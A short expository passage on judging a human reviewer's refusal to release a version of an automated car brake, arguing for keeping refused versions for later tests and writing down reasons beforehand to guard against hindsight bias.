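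A refusal is also hard to classify as a success. If the brake's gate owner refuses 0.80, no car uses it, so nobody observes the collisions it would have missed or the needless stops it would have prevented. The refusal may have saved a life or been a wrongful hold. The engineers' logs lack outcomes in the same way when the brake has already fired.

The manufacturer can recover some of this evidence by keeping each refused version and running it later against new recordings and track tests. If 0.80 brakes too late in a winter test that nobody had thought of when the gate owner refused it, that result supports the refusal, though perhaps for a different reason from the one on file. If several refused versions do well in every later test, the gate owner may be too strict. The file should contain the reviewer's reason and the evidence available that day, written before the later results arrive,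 because people who know how a case ended tend to remember having expected it.
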